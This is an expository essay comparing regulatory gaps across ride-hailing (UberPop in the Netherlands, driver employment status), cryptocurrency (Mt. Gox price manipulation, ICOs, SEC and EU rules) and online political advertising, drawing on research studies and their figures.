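The Dutch government kept its main restrictions, and Uber gave up its UberPop service. Uber had worked with licensed drivers in Amsterdam since late 2012, and the transport ministry tolerated small breaches of the taxi law, such as missing paper receipts. In July 2014 the company added UberPop, which let unlicensed people drive passengers in their own cars. *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy*, by Pelzer, Frenken and Boon, reconstructs what happened next from newspaper coverage and interviews with officials, taxi representatives and journalists. Uber's Dutch director did not give them an interview, so they relied on the company's public statements for its side of the story.

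Officials called UberPop illegal from the first day. The taxi law of 2000 required drivers to pass an exam and their cars to have a blue number plate and an on-board computer. A court agreed in December 2014. The authorities then prosecuted several drivers, and in March 2015 they raided Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. Uber paid the fines, as it had promised to do in Philadelphia, but it could not protect its drivers from a criminal record.

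In May 2015 the ministry announced a looser taxi law. Taxis no longer needed a meter or printed receipts, but the blue plate and the computer remained compulsory, which ruled out ordinary private cars. Uber ended UberPop that November and continued with licensed drivers. Counted from the launch, the window lasted five months if it ended with the court ruling, and at most 16 months, if it lasted until UberPop ended.

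Uber had used much the same methods as in America. It gathered more than 16,000 signatures, with little effect. Its lobbying persuaded parliament to let cities experiment with looser rules, but by February 2019 none had set up an experiment for UberPop. Pelzer and colleagues conclude that Uber coordinated its strategies poorly and so could not turn its popularity with passengers into a change in the law. They add that taxi drivers and the ministry both wanted to keep the on-board computer. Drivers saw it as a barrier to new competitors, and the ministry had recently given it a lot of government support.

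Two other differences from Texas probably mattered. About 80 per cent of Dutch taxi revenue came from contracts, for example to transport patients, so Uber had relatively few ordinary passengers to mobilise. The taxi law was already national, so Uber couldn't ask a friendlier legislature to overrule a hostile city.

Uber argued that it provided an information service, which EU law protects from many national restrictions. In December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in a case brought by a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona. The court held that a service like UberPop was a transport service, so member states could go on requiring licences for it.

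### Who gained

Uber and Lyft emerged from the regulatory gap with a lasting market position and, in most American states, a law that suited them. The CPUC's 2013 decision names four services: Lyft, Sidecar, InstantCab and UberX. InstantCab, by then called Summon, closed in November 2014 and Sidecar closed at the end of 2015, both within two and a half years of becoming legal.

Sidecar makes a useful comparison because it faced the same law as Uber. It offered rides in private cars first. It received the same $20,000 fine, signed an interim agreement as Uber did, and then worked under the same state rules. The most obvious difference was money. Press reports of Uber's funding rounds add up to roughly these totals:

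| Date | Uber's total funding to date |
|---|---|
| October 2010, first order to stop | Under $2 million |
| November 2012, first fines | About $50 million |
| September 2013, California's rules | About $300 million |
| June 2014, Colorado's statute | About $1.5 billion |
| December 2015, Sidecar closes | Over $5 billion |

Sidecar raised about $35 million in total. California charged $1,000 to apply for a permit and $100 a year after that, plus a third of one per cent of revenue, so permit fees can't have been what defeated the company. Growth was far more expensive. Uber and Lyft gave new passengers free rides and paid drivers to sign up, and the company with the most drivers could offer the shortest wait. Investors may have backed Uber because it was already growing faster, in which case its funding was partly a result of its success. But once Uber had so much more money, Sidecar had little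 chance of matching its prices.

Unclear law gave small groups an advantage mainly at the beginning. Uber was small in 2010, although its founders had sold companies before and knew investors. It won most of its state laws after raising more than a billion dollars, and a company with Sidecar's budget could not have hired lobbyists in 44 states. A team without such backing could enter the market while the law was unclear, but would have struggled to shape the law or survive the competition that came with legalisation.

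Some of the gains also came at the expense of people who had followed the rules. The philosopher Robert Hughes makes this objection to regulatory entrepreneurship in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, arguing that a company can't fairly expect others to respect its property while it ignores the rules its competitors have to follow. He applies this even to Philadelphia, though he has serious doubts about whether its taxi regulations are just. The companies usually replied that such rules stifled an innovation many consumers wanted. Both points can be true, and the documents don't show how much of Uber's growth came from a better service and how much from lower legal costs.

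The documents also can't show how many small groups tried. Agency orders name only the companies that regulators noticed, so they leave out founders who read the taxi code and gave up, and local services that ran quietly for a year and lost money. Two closures out of four is therefore not the failure rate for ride-hailing startups, which was probably higher. The documents can't show what would have happened without the lobbying either, because almost every state passed a law and the companies were active almost everywhere.

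### The drivers

Drivers, the smallest participants, could start earning within days if they had a car and a phone. But the companies set the terms and classified drivers as independent contractors, who generally have no right to a minimum wage or sick pay. Borkholder and colleagues cite an estimate that treating drivers as employees would raise the companies' operating costs by 30 per cent.

The gap over drivers' employment status lasted long after the rides became legal. In about half of the American states, the new ride-hailing laws presumed or declared that drivers were not employees, often with little debate. In Alaska, the labour department told Uber in 2015 that it had to pay workers' compensation taxes as an employer, but two years later the legislature passed a law saying that the drivers weren't employees. California's lawmakers instead adopted a stricter test in 2019 for who counts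 as a contractor. Uber, Lyft and other app companies then spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted their drivers from that test in return for limited benefits. Voters approved it in 2020, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 2024.

The European Union has tried to settle the question in the drivers' favour. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that anyone whose work a platform controls is an employee, and a company that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The directive also requires that a person, not an algorithm, decide whether to suspend or dismiss a worker. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

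Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia carried out the EU's platform work directive in time, Haász reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive. France had said it would be late, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws, according to Stawiska in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026).

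*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that on the day of the deadline the European Commission urged governments to act swiftly. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that don't, but such fines tend to come years late and are small relative to national budgets. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

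Courts and regulators have sometimes acted without waiting for the new laws. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that riders for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and the Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from the company. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. That is about 100 times the fine California imposed in 2016, so companies can no longer easily dismiss penalties as a cost of doing business. More than 14 years after the first rides in private cars, most of the EU has still not settled whether these workers are employees, so only the minimum length of the delay there is known.

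National laws may not close it either. In Germany, many food couriers work for subcontractors, not for the platform whose app they use. In October 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the federal government to draft a law and suggested requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracting, since a courier can be an employee on paper and still have no employer able or willing to pay.

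## Cryptocurrency: what the transaction records show

Cryptocurrency leaves a more complete record than ride-hailing does. Most payments appear in a public ledger whether or not anyone complains, so researchers can count the entrants who failed as well as those who became famous, and sometimes add up how much they took.

Bitcoin is digital money that no government or company issues. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched it in 2009. Thousands of computers hold copies of its ledger, the blockchain, which lists every payment but identifies the payer and recipient only by strings of characters. Most people get their first bitcoins through an exchange, a company that swaps them for dollars or other currencies and usually holds its customers' balances, much as a bank does. From 2013, developers also created digital tokens and sold them to the public to fund projects. These sales became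 known as initial coin offerings (ICOs).

The public ledger has a large gap because an exchange normally records trades between its customers in its own database rather than on the blockchain. To see who bought from whom, a researcher needs those internal records. Exchanges rarely share them, but in one important case somebody leaked them.

### Mt. Gox

Mt. Gox, a company in Tokyo, was the leading bitcoin exchange in 2013. It collapsed in early 2014 amid allegations of theft, and its transaction history appeared online. The files covered about 18 million matched purchases and sales between April 2011 and November 2013, with a user number for each trader. Bloggers soon spotted accounts that behaved oddly. In *Price Manipulation in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018), Gandal, Hamrick and colleagues confirmed much of what the bloggers had found and estimated the accounts' effect on the market.

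The bloggers called the suspicious traders Markus and Willy. Markus was a single account, active between February and September 2013. It acquired 335,898 bitcoins, worth about $76 million, but no real customer received the money it supposedly paid. Willy started less than eight hours after Markus stopped for good. It was a series of 49 accounts that operated one after another. Each spent exactly $2.5 million on bitcoins, sold none and then stopped trading. By the end of November, Willy had acquired 268,132 bitcoins for a nominal $112 million. Together the two accumulated about 600,000 bitcoins, probably without paying for any of them.

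Mark Karpelès, the former chief executive of Mt. Gox, confirmed at his trial in Japan that the exchange itself had run the Willy accounts. The buyer was therefore the operator of the marketplace, who could write any balance into the database.

Gandal and colleagues suggest two motives. Mt. Gox collected a fee on each trade, and heavy buying encouraged others to trade. The exchange may also have been hiding a loss, since one theory holds that hackers had stolen about 650,000 of its bitcoins in 2011. Suppose a customer has a balance of ten bitcoins that the exchange no longer holds. If she asks to withdraw them, the exchange has to find ten bitcoins at once. But if Willy buys them from her for $2,000, she has a dollar balance instead, and the exchange can blame its bank when the dollars are slow to arrive. This works as long as most customers don't withdraw their dollars.

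To estimate the effect on the price, the researchers compared days when the accounts bought with days when they didn't. The price rose by about 4 per cent on average on days with suspicious trades and fell slightly on other days. The difference was largest in the last three months of the data, when the price rose by an average of $21.85 on the 50 days when Willy bought and fell by an average of $0.88 on the other 41. That adds up to a gain of about $1,090 on Willy's days and a loss of about $36 on the rest. So practically all of bitcoin's climb that autumn, from around $150 to more than $1,000 in two months, happened on days when Willy was buying.

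Prices on the other main exchanges moved almost identically, presumably because traders bought wherever bitcoins were cheaper. A regression that allowed for cyberattacks on exchanges put Willy's effect at $21.65 a day, close to the estimate from the simple comparison. Gandal and colleagues concluded that this single actor probably caused the spike.

That inference depends on why Willy bought on some days and not others. Trading across the four main exchanges was nearly three times as heavy on days when Willy bought, even though Willy accounted for only about 6 per cent of it. Gandal and colleagues think the purchases sent a signal that drew in other buyers. But Mt. Gox may instead have switched Willy on when the market was already busy, perhaps because customers were then more likely to withdraw bitcoins that the exchange didn't have. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations.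 It also has no variable for news, such as the surge of Chinese buying and the fairly friendly US Senate hearing in late 2013.

Willy probably pushed the price up, but it's hard to believe that such a small share of trading could have multiplied the price by seven unless many other people were already eager to buy. Gandal and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not prove that Willy caused the rise, although they had called it the "primary cause" in an earlier summary for VoxEU, an economics website.

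The records are weaker evidence of how much anyone gained. The two accounts' purchases had a face value of $188 million, but many of the coins may have existed only as entries in Mt. Gox's database. The exchange gained fees and a few more months before it failed.

Manipulating a smaller coin would have taken much less money. Gandal and colleagues counted about 80 cryptocurrencies in 2013 and 843 by 2017, of which 308 had a peak total value between $1 million and $100 million. On days when trading in one of these smaller coins jumped to at least two and a half times its monthly average, its price rose by an average of 26.8 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent on other days. The medians were 1.5 per cent and zero, so a few extreme days produced most of the difference. Such jumps could be innocent, and it is hard to tell whether they were manipulation without leaked user IDs.

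### What token sales raised

An initial coin offering (ICO) let a small group raise money from strangers without a bank, a stock exchange or a venture capitalist. The group typically published a description of its project, called a white paper, and wrote a program that issued tokens on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run software. Buyers paid in cryptocurrency. In the best-known sales, most issuers promised that the token would buy a future service. Howell, Niessner and Yermack (2018), in *Initial Coin Offerings*, compare this to selling the seats in a stadium before building it.

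The simplest token offerings cost the issuer almost nothing. The founder of Pillar, a digital identity company, failed to get venture capital and then raised $25 million by selling tokens. The Basic Attention Token, a currency for advertising in the Brave web browser, raised $35 million in 24 seconds. Because issuers were paid before they had built anything, they had a very short build-up time and could use nearly the whole window. A ride-hailing company, by contrast, had to spend years and a lot of investors' money on growth.

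CoinSchedule, a website that tracked offerings, put the total raised at more than $31 billion between January 2016 and August 2019. Its yearly figures were roughly $0.1 billion for 2016, $6 billion to $7 billion for 2017, and over $20 billion for 2018. These totals depend heavily on which offerings a tracker includes and whether it accepts issuers' own figures.

The first version of Howell and colleagues' study covered 453 offerings that raised $5.7 billion. A 2019 revision covered all 1,520 offerings that another tracker, TokenData, had listed by April 2018. The larger sample is close to a full list of entrants, which is missing for ride-hailing, because it includes 254 offerings that were never completed. The researchers could find the amount raised for only 580 offerings, which collected $12.9 billion in total.

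One offering, for a blockchain called EOS, raised $4.2 billion of this, or about a third. The next largest, Tezos, raised $230 million. The average offering raised $22 million, or about $15 million without EOS, and the median was $7.4 million. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) uses a larger dataset that runs to 2021 and finds that the top 5 per cent of offerings raised about 65 per cent of the money.

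Even the median is a large sum for a few programmers with a white paper. But it probably overstates what a typical entrant could expect, because issuers who raised little had less reason to publicise the amount. If all the offerings with unknown amounts raised less than $7.4 million, only 290 of the 1,520, or 19 per cent, raised more.

Some of the proceeds went to exchanges, which became new gatekeepers. Buyers wanted tokens they could resell, so issuers needed an exchange to list them. In 2017 some exchanges reportedly charged between $1 million and $3 million for a listing, while listing shares on NASDAQ cost $300,000 at most. About half of the completed offerings had a listing by November 2018.

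By then, 30 per cent of the issuers had failed. Howell and colleagues counted an issuer as failed only if it had no working website, its token was missing from the main price-tracking site, and a search found no other sign of activity. A dormant project that still had a working website would not have counted. Most of the offerings were also less than two years old, so the eventual failure rate must be higher. In July 2019, the median issuer had four people on LinkedIn who claimed to work for it.

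Frauds are harder to count, because a project whose founder gave up can leave the same records as one whose founder never meant to start. Satis Group, a firm that advised on token sales, classed about four in five of the 2017 offerings as scams but estimated that they took only about a tenth of the money. Its definition was broad and relied partly on what people in the industry thought of a project. If the estimate is roughly right, most fraudulent issuers made little, and most of the investors' money went to groups that at least intended to build something.

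Anyone could issue a token, but issuers did better if they had some of the advantages that matter in ordinary finance, such as experience and connections. Howell and colleagues found that issuers were more likely to survive, or had more employees, a year or two later when the white paper included a budget, when the team had to wait before selling its own tokens, when venture capitalists had already invested, or when the founder had started a company before or worked in computer science.

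### The DAO Report and the shift to Europe

On 25 July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a report on The DAO, an investment fund that ran as software on Ethereum until a hacker drained much of its money in 2016. The SEC concluded that the fund's tokens were securities, like shares, so selling them to Americans required registration or an exemption.

The report applied an existing test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, under which a scheme is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from someone else's efforts. Howell and colleagues found that 47 per cent of the tokens in their sample had no apparent use except as an investment, and considered such tokens almost certainly securities under this test. The objection that existing law usually covers a new practice therefore held for much of the ICO market. But before the report, the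 SEC hadn't applied that law to token sales, and many issuers had assumed that it wouldn't.

Because one country's regulator published the report on a known day, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some people and not for others. If the report frightened issuers away from the United States, offerings should have increased elsewhere. Europe was an obvious destination because EU authorities had issued only warnings, and Switzerland, Estonia and Malta were among the countries that welcomed token businesses or gave them early guidance.

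Sharma and colleagues counted the offerings in eight regions of the world in each of the 96 months from January 2014 to December 2021. They estimated that Europe had 13.88 more offerings a month after the report, relative to other regions, than its earlier position would suggest. The monthly averages, worked out from their totals, show where this number comes from:

| Offerings per month | Before July 2017 | From July 2017 | Increase | Growth |
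|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.6 | 18.7 | 16.1 | 7.2-fold |
| Average of the seven other regions | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5.4-fold |

The estimate of about 14 is the difference between the two increases. Much of it reflects general growth, because the whole market was booming and Europe started from a much higher level than the average region. If Europe had grown at the same rate as everywhere else, it would have reached about 14 offerings a month. It reached almost 19, so the increase beyond general growth was closer to 5 a month than to the estimated 14. Europe's share of the world's offerings rose from 43 to 50 per cent.

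Sharma and colleagues also found a statistically significant increase for Europe in versions of the analysis that compare proportional growth. A fairly modest shift probably did occur. When they left out six popular jurisdictions (Switzerland, Britain, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar), the main estimate fell from 13.88 to 5.66.

There is less evidence that the offerings came from America. As a check, repeating the calculation as if each of the other regions had been the one affected gave a small increase for North America, about 1.3 offerings a month, when an exodus should have produced a fall. The American market seems to have kept growing while Europe's grew faster. Europe had the largest result of the eight regions, but it would rank first one time in eight by chance alone.

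Other events could also explain the timing. China and South Korea both banned ICOs in September 2017, weeks after the SEC's report, and some Asian issuers may have moved to Europe in response. Sharma and colleagues found nearly the same estimate when they left Asia out of the comparison, but this doesn't rule out such moves, because an issuer who left Seoul for Zug would still appear in the European count. They warn against strong causal claims, citing the small number of regions and other changes in crypto markets at the time. They also note that an issuer's recorded location may be its legal address rather than where its staff worked. An issuer could therefore have moved by doing little more than registering a foundation in Switzerland.

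Because token issuers can move easily, one regulator's enforcement can end the window for those unable or unwilling to move while leaving it open for the rest. An issuer in Zug could sell to most of the world, whereas Uber had to operate in Austin to serve riders there. About 19 per cent of the issuers in Howell and colleagues' sample said their offerings were closed to US residents, though buyers' anonymity made this hard to enforce.

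### How the window closed

Token sales, stablecoins and exchanges each came under control at a different time, and in the United States the process is unfinished.

| Practice | Where | Limit | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered token sales | United States | Existing securities law | SEC cases from September 2017 |
| Issuing stablecoins | European Union | MiCA regulation | June 2024 |
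| Other token sales, and exchanges | European Union | MiCA regulation | December 2024, with up to 18 months' grace for existing firms |
| Issuing stablecoins | United States | GENIUS Act of 2025 | By January 2027 |
| Trading in most other tokens | United States | Clarity Act | Not passed |

A project called Mastercoin held the first widely recognised ICO in July 2013. The SEC brought its first ICO case in September 2017, against a man who had sold tokens supposedly backed by property and diamonds that he didn't own. In December it stopped a token sale by Munchee, a California company with a restaurant-review app, without alleging fraud. Munchee returned the money after the SEC contacted it. The response lag from Mastercoin's ICO to the Munchee case was 53 months. Mastercoin was a small group, so the diffusion delay was zero and the window was also 53 months.

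Yet issuers raised the largest amounts around and after the supposed closing date. The EOS sale opened a month before the DAO Report and ran until June 2018. In November 2018, the SEC was still settling with two issuers, Airfox and Paragon, over offerings from 2017. The SEC had the staff for only a few cases at a time, so an issuer could reasonably guess that it wouldn't be pursued. The collapse of token prices during 2018 may have affected the typical issuer more than the SEC did.

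The EU instead wrote a new law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA), adopted in 2023. It requires most issuers to publish a white paper with prescribed contents, and exchanges to obtain a licence that is valid throughout the EU. These rules began to apply about six years after the ICO boom ended, too late to limit what early issuers raised, but newcomers now have to pay for compliance.

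Stablecoins are tokens that issuers promise to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The best known, Tether, dates from 2014. The Senate passed the GENIUS Act by 68–30 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery), and President Trump signed it in July 2025. It requires issuers to have a licence and to hold safe assets worth as much as the coins they issue. The law takes effect by January 2027, more than 12 years after Tether's launch. The act bans interest on stablecoins, but companies that hold them for customers can get round the ban. This loophole has already caused a dispute, and *Senate Adjourns Without Clarity Act Vote* (Ostroff and Sommerfield, 2026) reports that the American Bankers Association has urged senators to close it. This sequence is what one would expect from Kane's account of banks and their regulators.

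The Clarity Act would cover most of the rest of the American market. It would divide oversight between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which would get the larger share. The House passed a version 294–134 in July 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee approved the bill 15–9 in May 2026. On 15 September 2026 the full Senate voted 49–50 on taking it up, 11 short of the 60 votes needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). One of the four, Thom Tillis, switched to "no" only as a procedural matter.

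The week before, Tillis had predicted that the bill would fail unless the White House compromised on its ethics provisions (Everett, 2026, *Senate Republicans say crypto bill likely to fail*). The other three Republicans worried about the effect on lending by community banks, and Democrats thought the rules too lenient. The industry's political spending didn't overcome these objections. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), a piece hostile to the industry, puts its spending on the 2026 midterm elections at $206 million by mid-September, more than any other corporate interest. Uber had spent far less to win over state legislatures, but it could choose among 50 of them and lose in a few, while the crypto companies needed the Senate, where 41 opponents could block the bill.

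The CLARITY Act was still stalled in November. It expires if the Senate doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thought passage unlikely. House Democrats were discussing a broader bill of their own. Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues (2026) reported in *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed* that the CFTC planned to go ahead with crypto rules whether or not the act passed.

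Without a statute, American crypto policy depends on who is president. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) contrasts the SEC's aggressive approach under President Biden with its approach under Trump, who put a former adviser to the industry in charge. A gap closed only by enforcement can therefore reopen when the enforcers change, which a single closing date for the American crypto market would not show.

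### Which pioneers lasted

Most early exchanges didn't last long. Gandal and colleagues cite a finding that 45 per cent of bitcoin exchanges had already closed by early 2013. Even among the four that handled over 80 per cent of trading between bitcoin and the dollar that year, only two survived:

- Mt. Gox went bankrupt in 2014. In 2019 a Tokyo court convicted Karpelès of falsifying records and gave him a suspended sentence, but acquitted him of embezzlement.
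- BTC-e closed in July 2017, when American authorities seized its website and charged one of its operators, Alexander Vinnik, with money laundering. He pleaded guilty in 2024.
- Bitstamp obtained licences and stayed in business. Robinhood, an American share-trading company, bought it in 2025 for about $200 million.
- Bitfinex still operates. In 2021 it and Tether paid $18.5 million to settle claims by New York's attorney general that they had misled customers about Tether's reserves.

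Coinbase, which started in San Francisco in 2012, became the largest American exchange and went public in 2021. The SEC sued it in 2023 for operating without registration and dropped the case in 2025. Coinbase has since pressed for the Clarity Act, and its vice chair told NPR that even people who hate crypto should want it regulated. This fits Rinehart's observation that large companies often prefer a clear rule to an uncertain one. A licensing system would also cost Coinbase a much smaller share of its revenue than it would a new competitor.

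Binance started in July 2017 with about $15 million from its own token sale and was the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange within a year. In 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking American money-laundering and licensing laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, nearly 300 times what the token sale had raised. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison and Trump later pardoned him, while Binance remained the largest exchange.

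The SEC treated the largest token issuer more leniently than two much smaller ones. Block.one, the company behind EOS, paid $24 million in 2019 for selling unregistered securities, about 0.6 per cent of the $4.2 billion it had raised. The SEC didn't make Block.one offer refunds. Airfox and Paragon had raised about $15 million and $12 million. In 2018 the SEC fined each of them $250,000, or about 2 per cent of what they had raised, and made them register their tokens and offer buyers their money back. Paragon filed for bankruptcy the next year.

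## Political advertising on social media: what experiments and ad archives show

Political advertisers on social media had less to fear from regulators than token issuers did. For about ten years they could advertise to American voters on Facebook without telling them who paid for the ads. They also left much worse records, since Facebook kept no public list of political ads until 2018. Researchers have partly made up for this with experiments in which they control who sees the ads and compare how people behave.

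### How the rules fell behind

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign finance law, at first exempted the whole internet from its advertising rules. According to the FEC, a federal court rejected this exemption in 2004, and the commission then had to decide which online messages counted as advertising. The FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) counted only messages that someone pays to place on another person's website, and bloggers and volunteers would face almost no regulation.

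In November 2007 Facebook opened a self-service system that let anyone with a payment card buy an ad and choose its audience. A county council candidate could use it as soon as a senator could. The 2006 rule covered such ads in principle, but *Online Political Advertising in the United States*, by Fowler, Franz and Ridout, describes two large gaps.

A 2002 law required outside groups to report any television or radio ad that featured a federal candidate shortly before an election, even if the ad didn't tell people how to vote. Congress hadn't extended this rule to the internet. A group that wasn't registered with the FEC could run a Facebook ad attacking a candidate the day before the election and report nothing, as long as the ad didn't explicitly tell people how to vote.

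The other gap concerned the "paid for by" line, known as a disclaimer. The FEC exempts items such as pens and bumper stickers, which are too small to fit one. In 2011 Facebook asked whether its ads, which were then tiny, were exempt too. The commissioners deadlocked, and advertisers took this to mean they could leave the line out.

Borrell Associates, a research firm, put digital advertising at $71 million in 2014, less than 1 per cent of American political ad spending. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, cites figures showing that it had reached $1.6 billion, or 18 per cent, by 2020. Such estimates are rough. Borrell had projected $1.8 billion for 2018, more than the 2020 figure, even though 2018 had no presidential race.

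In autumn 2017 Facebook admitted that fake accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a pro-Kremlin Russian organisation, had bought about 3,000 ads around the 2016 election for roughly $100,000. US law bars foreigners from spending money on American elections, but most of these ads dealt with divisive issues and didn't ask for votes, so nobody had to report them. Facebook had also done little to check who was buying.

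Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain responded that October with the Honest Ads Act, which would have extended the television reporting rule to online ads and created a public archive of them. Congress has never passed it. In mid-2018, Facebook, Google and Twitter tried to get ahead of legislation by adopting parts of the idea themselves. Each opened an archive of political ads. Facebook also began requiring disclaimers and mailed each political advertiser a code to confirm an American address.

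| Step | When | Years after Facebook's ad system opened |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can buy a targeted ad on Facebook | November 2007 | 0 |
| The FEC considers Facebook ads and deadlocks | 2011 | About 4 |
| Facebook requires disclaimers and checks addresses | May 2018 | 10.5 |
| An FEC rule requires disclaimers on online ads | March 2023 | 15 |
| An EU regulation on political advertising applies | October 2025 | 18 |
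| Outside groups must report online issue ads to the FEC | Not yet | More than 19 |

If the gap is measured up to the point when advertisers had to say who paid, it lasted ten and a half years in the United States and ended when a private company required disclosure. New York State had passed its own disclosure law a month earlier. By comparison, federal regulators took less than three weeks to act against AI-generated robocalls in 2024. Congress still hasn't closed the gap for outside groups' issue ads, so its full length isn't yet known.

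The FEC's disclaimer rule came almost five years after Facebook's. It allows a shortened disclaimer where the full one would fill more than a quarter of the ad. At the start of May 2025, the commission could not open investigations because it had only three members and needed four to do so.

Platforms' own limits on political ads can be stricter than the law, but they are easier to reverse. Twitter stopped selling political ads in late 2019, then resumed in 2023 under a new owner. Big campaigns can also negotiate through a platform's sales representatives, whom a candidate with a $500 budget is unlikely to have. Fowler and colleagues describe research by Kreiss and McGregor, who found that sales staff at companies like Facebook sometimes argued their political clients' case to the colleagues who set the rules. In one dispute, Facebook took down posts that used a doctored newspaper headline,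 but then suggested that the same headline was acceptable in a video.

The European Union's regulation requires political ads to show who paid for them, how much, and whether they were targeted. Advertisers need a person's explicit consent to use personal data for targeting, and sponsors from outside the EU can't buy ads in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said the rules were too uncertain and difficult to apply, and had stopped selling political ads in the EU by the time the regulation took effect. The law was meant to make political advertising transparent, but on the largest platforms it ended paid political advertising for village councillors as well as governing parties.

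### Who could advertise

Facebook's archive let researchers count political advertisers for the first time. *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2020) combined the archive with television records for all federal, statewide and state legislative candidates in the 2018 American elections. It found that a much broader range of candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, especially in races for lower offices. Of nearly 7,300 candidates who advertised, about 6,000 used only Facebook, a little over 1,000 used both, and 242 used only television, according to Washington State University's *Facebook political ads more partisan, less negative than TV* (2020).

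More than five candidates advertised on Facebook for each one who advertised on television. For state legislative candidates the ratio was more than ten to one, according to Tech for Campaigns' *2020 Political Digital Advertising Report*, which cites research from Wesleyan University. Tech for Campaigns runs digital ads for Democrats and has an interest in promoting such ads, but its explanation is convincing. A television station's signal usually covers many legislative districts, so a candidate who advertises there pays to reach many people who can't vote for her. On Facebook she can limit her ads mostly to her own district.

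This is the clearest evidence of wide access in any of the cases so far. Thousands of people with small budgets used the same tool as presidential candidates, without needing investors or lawyers. But the count gives equal weight to a candidate who spent $50 and one who spent $5 million. It also includes no earlier year for comparison, so it doesn't show how many of these candidates would once have relied on leaflets and how many would not have advertised at all.

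### What newcomers gained

Money is easier to trace than ads because American campaigns have to report their donations. Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2020), in *Social Media and Political Contributions*, used these reports to study 1,834 candidates for Congress who had opened Twitter accounts by 2014. They measured how weekly donations changed after candidates joined, and compared states where many people used Twitter with states where few did. If Twitter itself brings in money, donations should rise more where many people use it. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, since a candidate might join Twitter just as her campaign takes off.

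Joining Twitter raised donations only for political newcomers. In 2009, weekly donations of under $1,000 to candidates who had never been elected to Congress rose by 4.7 per cent more in states where Twitter use was high than in states where it was low, in the month the candidate joined. By 2014 the difference was 41.4 per cent. For experienced politicians, whom voters already knew, the estimates were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the extra money came from people who had not given to the candidate before, which suggests that Twitter helped mainly by making potential donors aware of the candidate.

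The gain over a whole campaign was modest. Across all candidates, it was between about $2,600 and $7,700 in 2014, depending on how long the effect lasted. Petrova and colleagues put this at 0.7 to 2 per cent of what an average House candidate raised, and 1 to 3.1 per cent for a new one. The calculation uses the same dollar amounts for both, so the second range is higher only because new candidates raise less. The weekly figures are better evidence that newcomers gained more.

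The main risk in this design is that candidates did something else in the same week that also worked better in high-Twitter states. Petrova and colleagues found no matching jump in campaign spending, television advertising or news coverage. They couldn't observe some activities, such as an unpaid email drive, but a hidden cause would have to be fairly unusual to produce the same pattern.

These gains may not have lasted. In *The Returns to Viral Media*, Boken, Draca and colleagues studied members of Congress in 2019 and 2020. They found that attention on Twitter brought in small donations, but that the returns were so concentrated that they resembled a winner-takes-all market. These politicians already held office, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but a newcomer who joined Twitter in 2010 had far fewer rivals for attention than one who joined in 2020.

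Petrova and colleagues studied free accounts, which European candidates can still use. But losing paid ads may hurt newcomers most, because they have few followers to see their free posts.

### What the ads did to voters

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023), the largest field experiment, measured the effect of an entire advertising campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over the eight months before the 2020 presidential election on ads that mostly attacked Donald Trump and promoted Joe Biden. It targeted voters in five battleground states who followed politics little and might be open to persuasion. Before the campaign, it randomly assigned some of these voters to a control group that would never see its ads. The researchers then used official voting records to compare turnout among 1.7 million people in the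 target group and 288,000 in the control group.

Acronym served an average of 754 ads to each person it found online. Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the target group than in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The campaign seems to have raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

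That difference of 0.7 points is only just statistically significant. The researchers had planned to compare voters by party registration, but that information was missing for most of the sample, so they used a score that predicts support for Trump instead. They switched after seeing the early voting data, where the difference later proved to be largest, but before seeing final turnout. But Acronym could match only about 60 per cent of its targets to online accounts, so the effect on people who saw the ads was probably larger than the average for the group.

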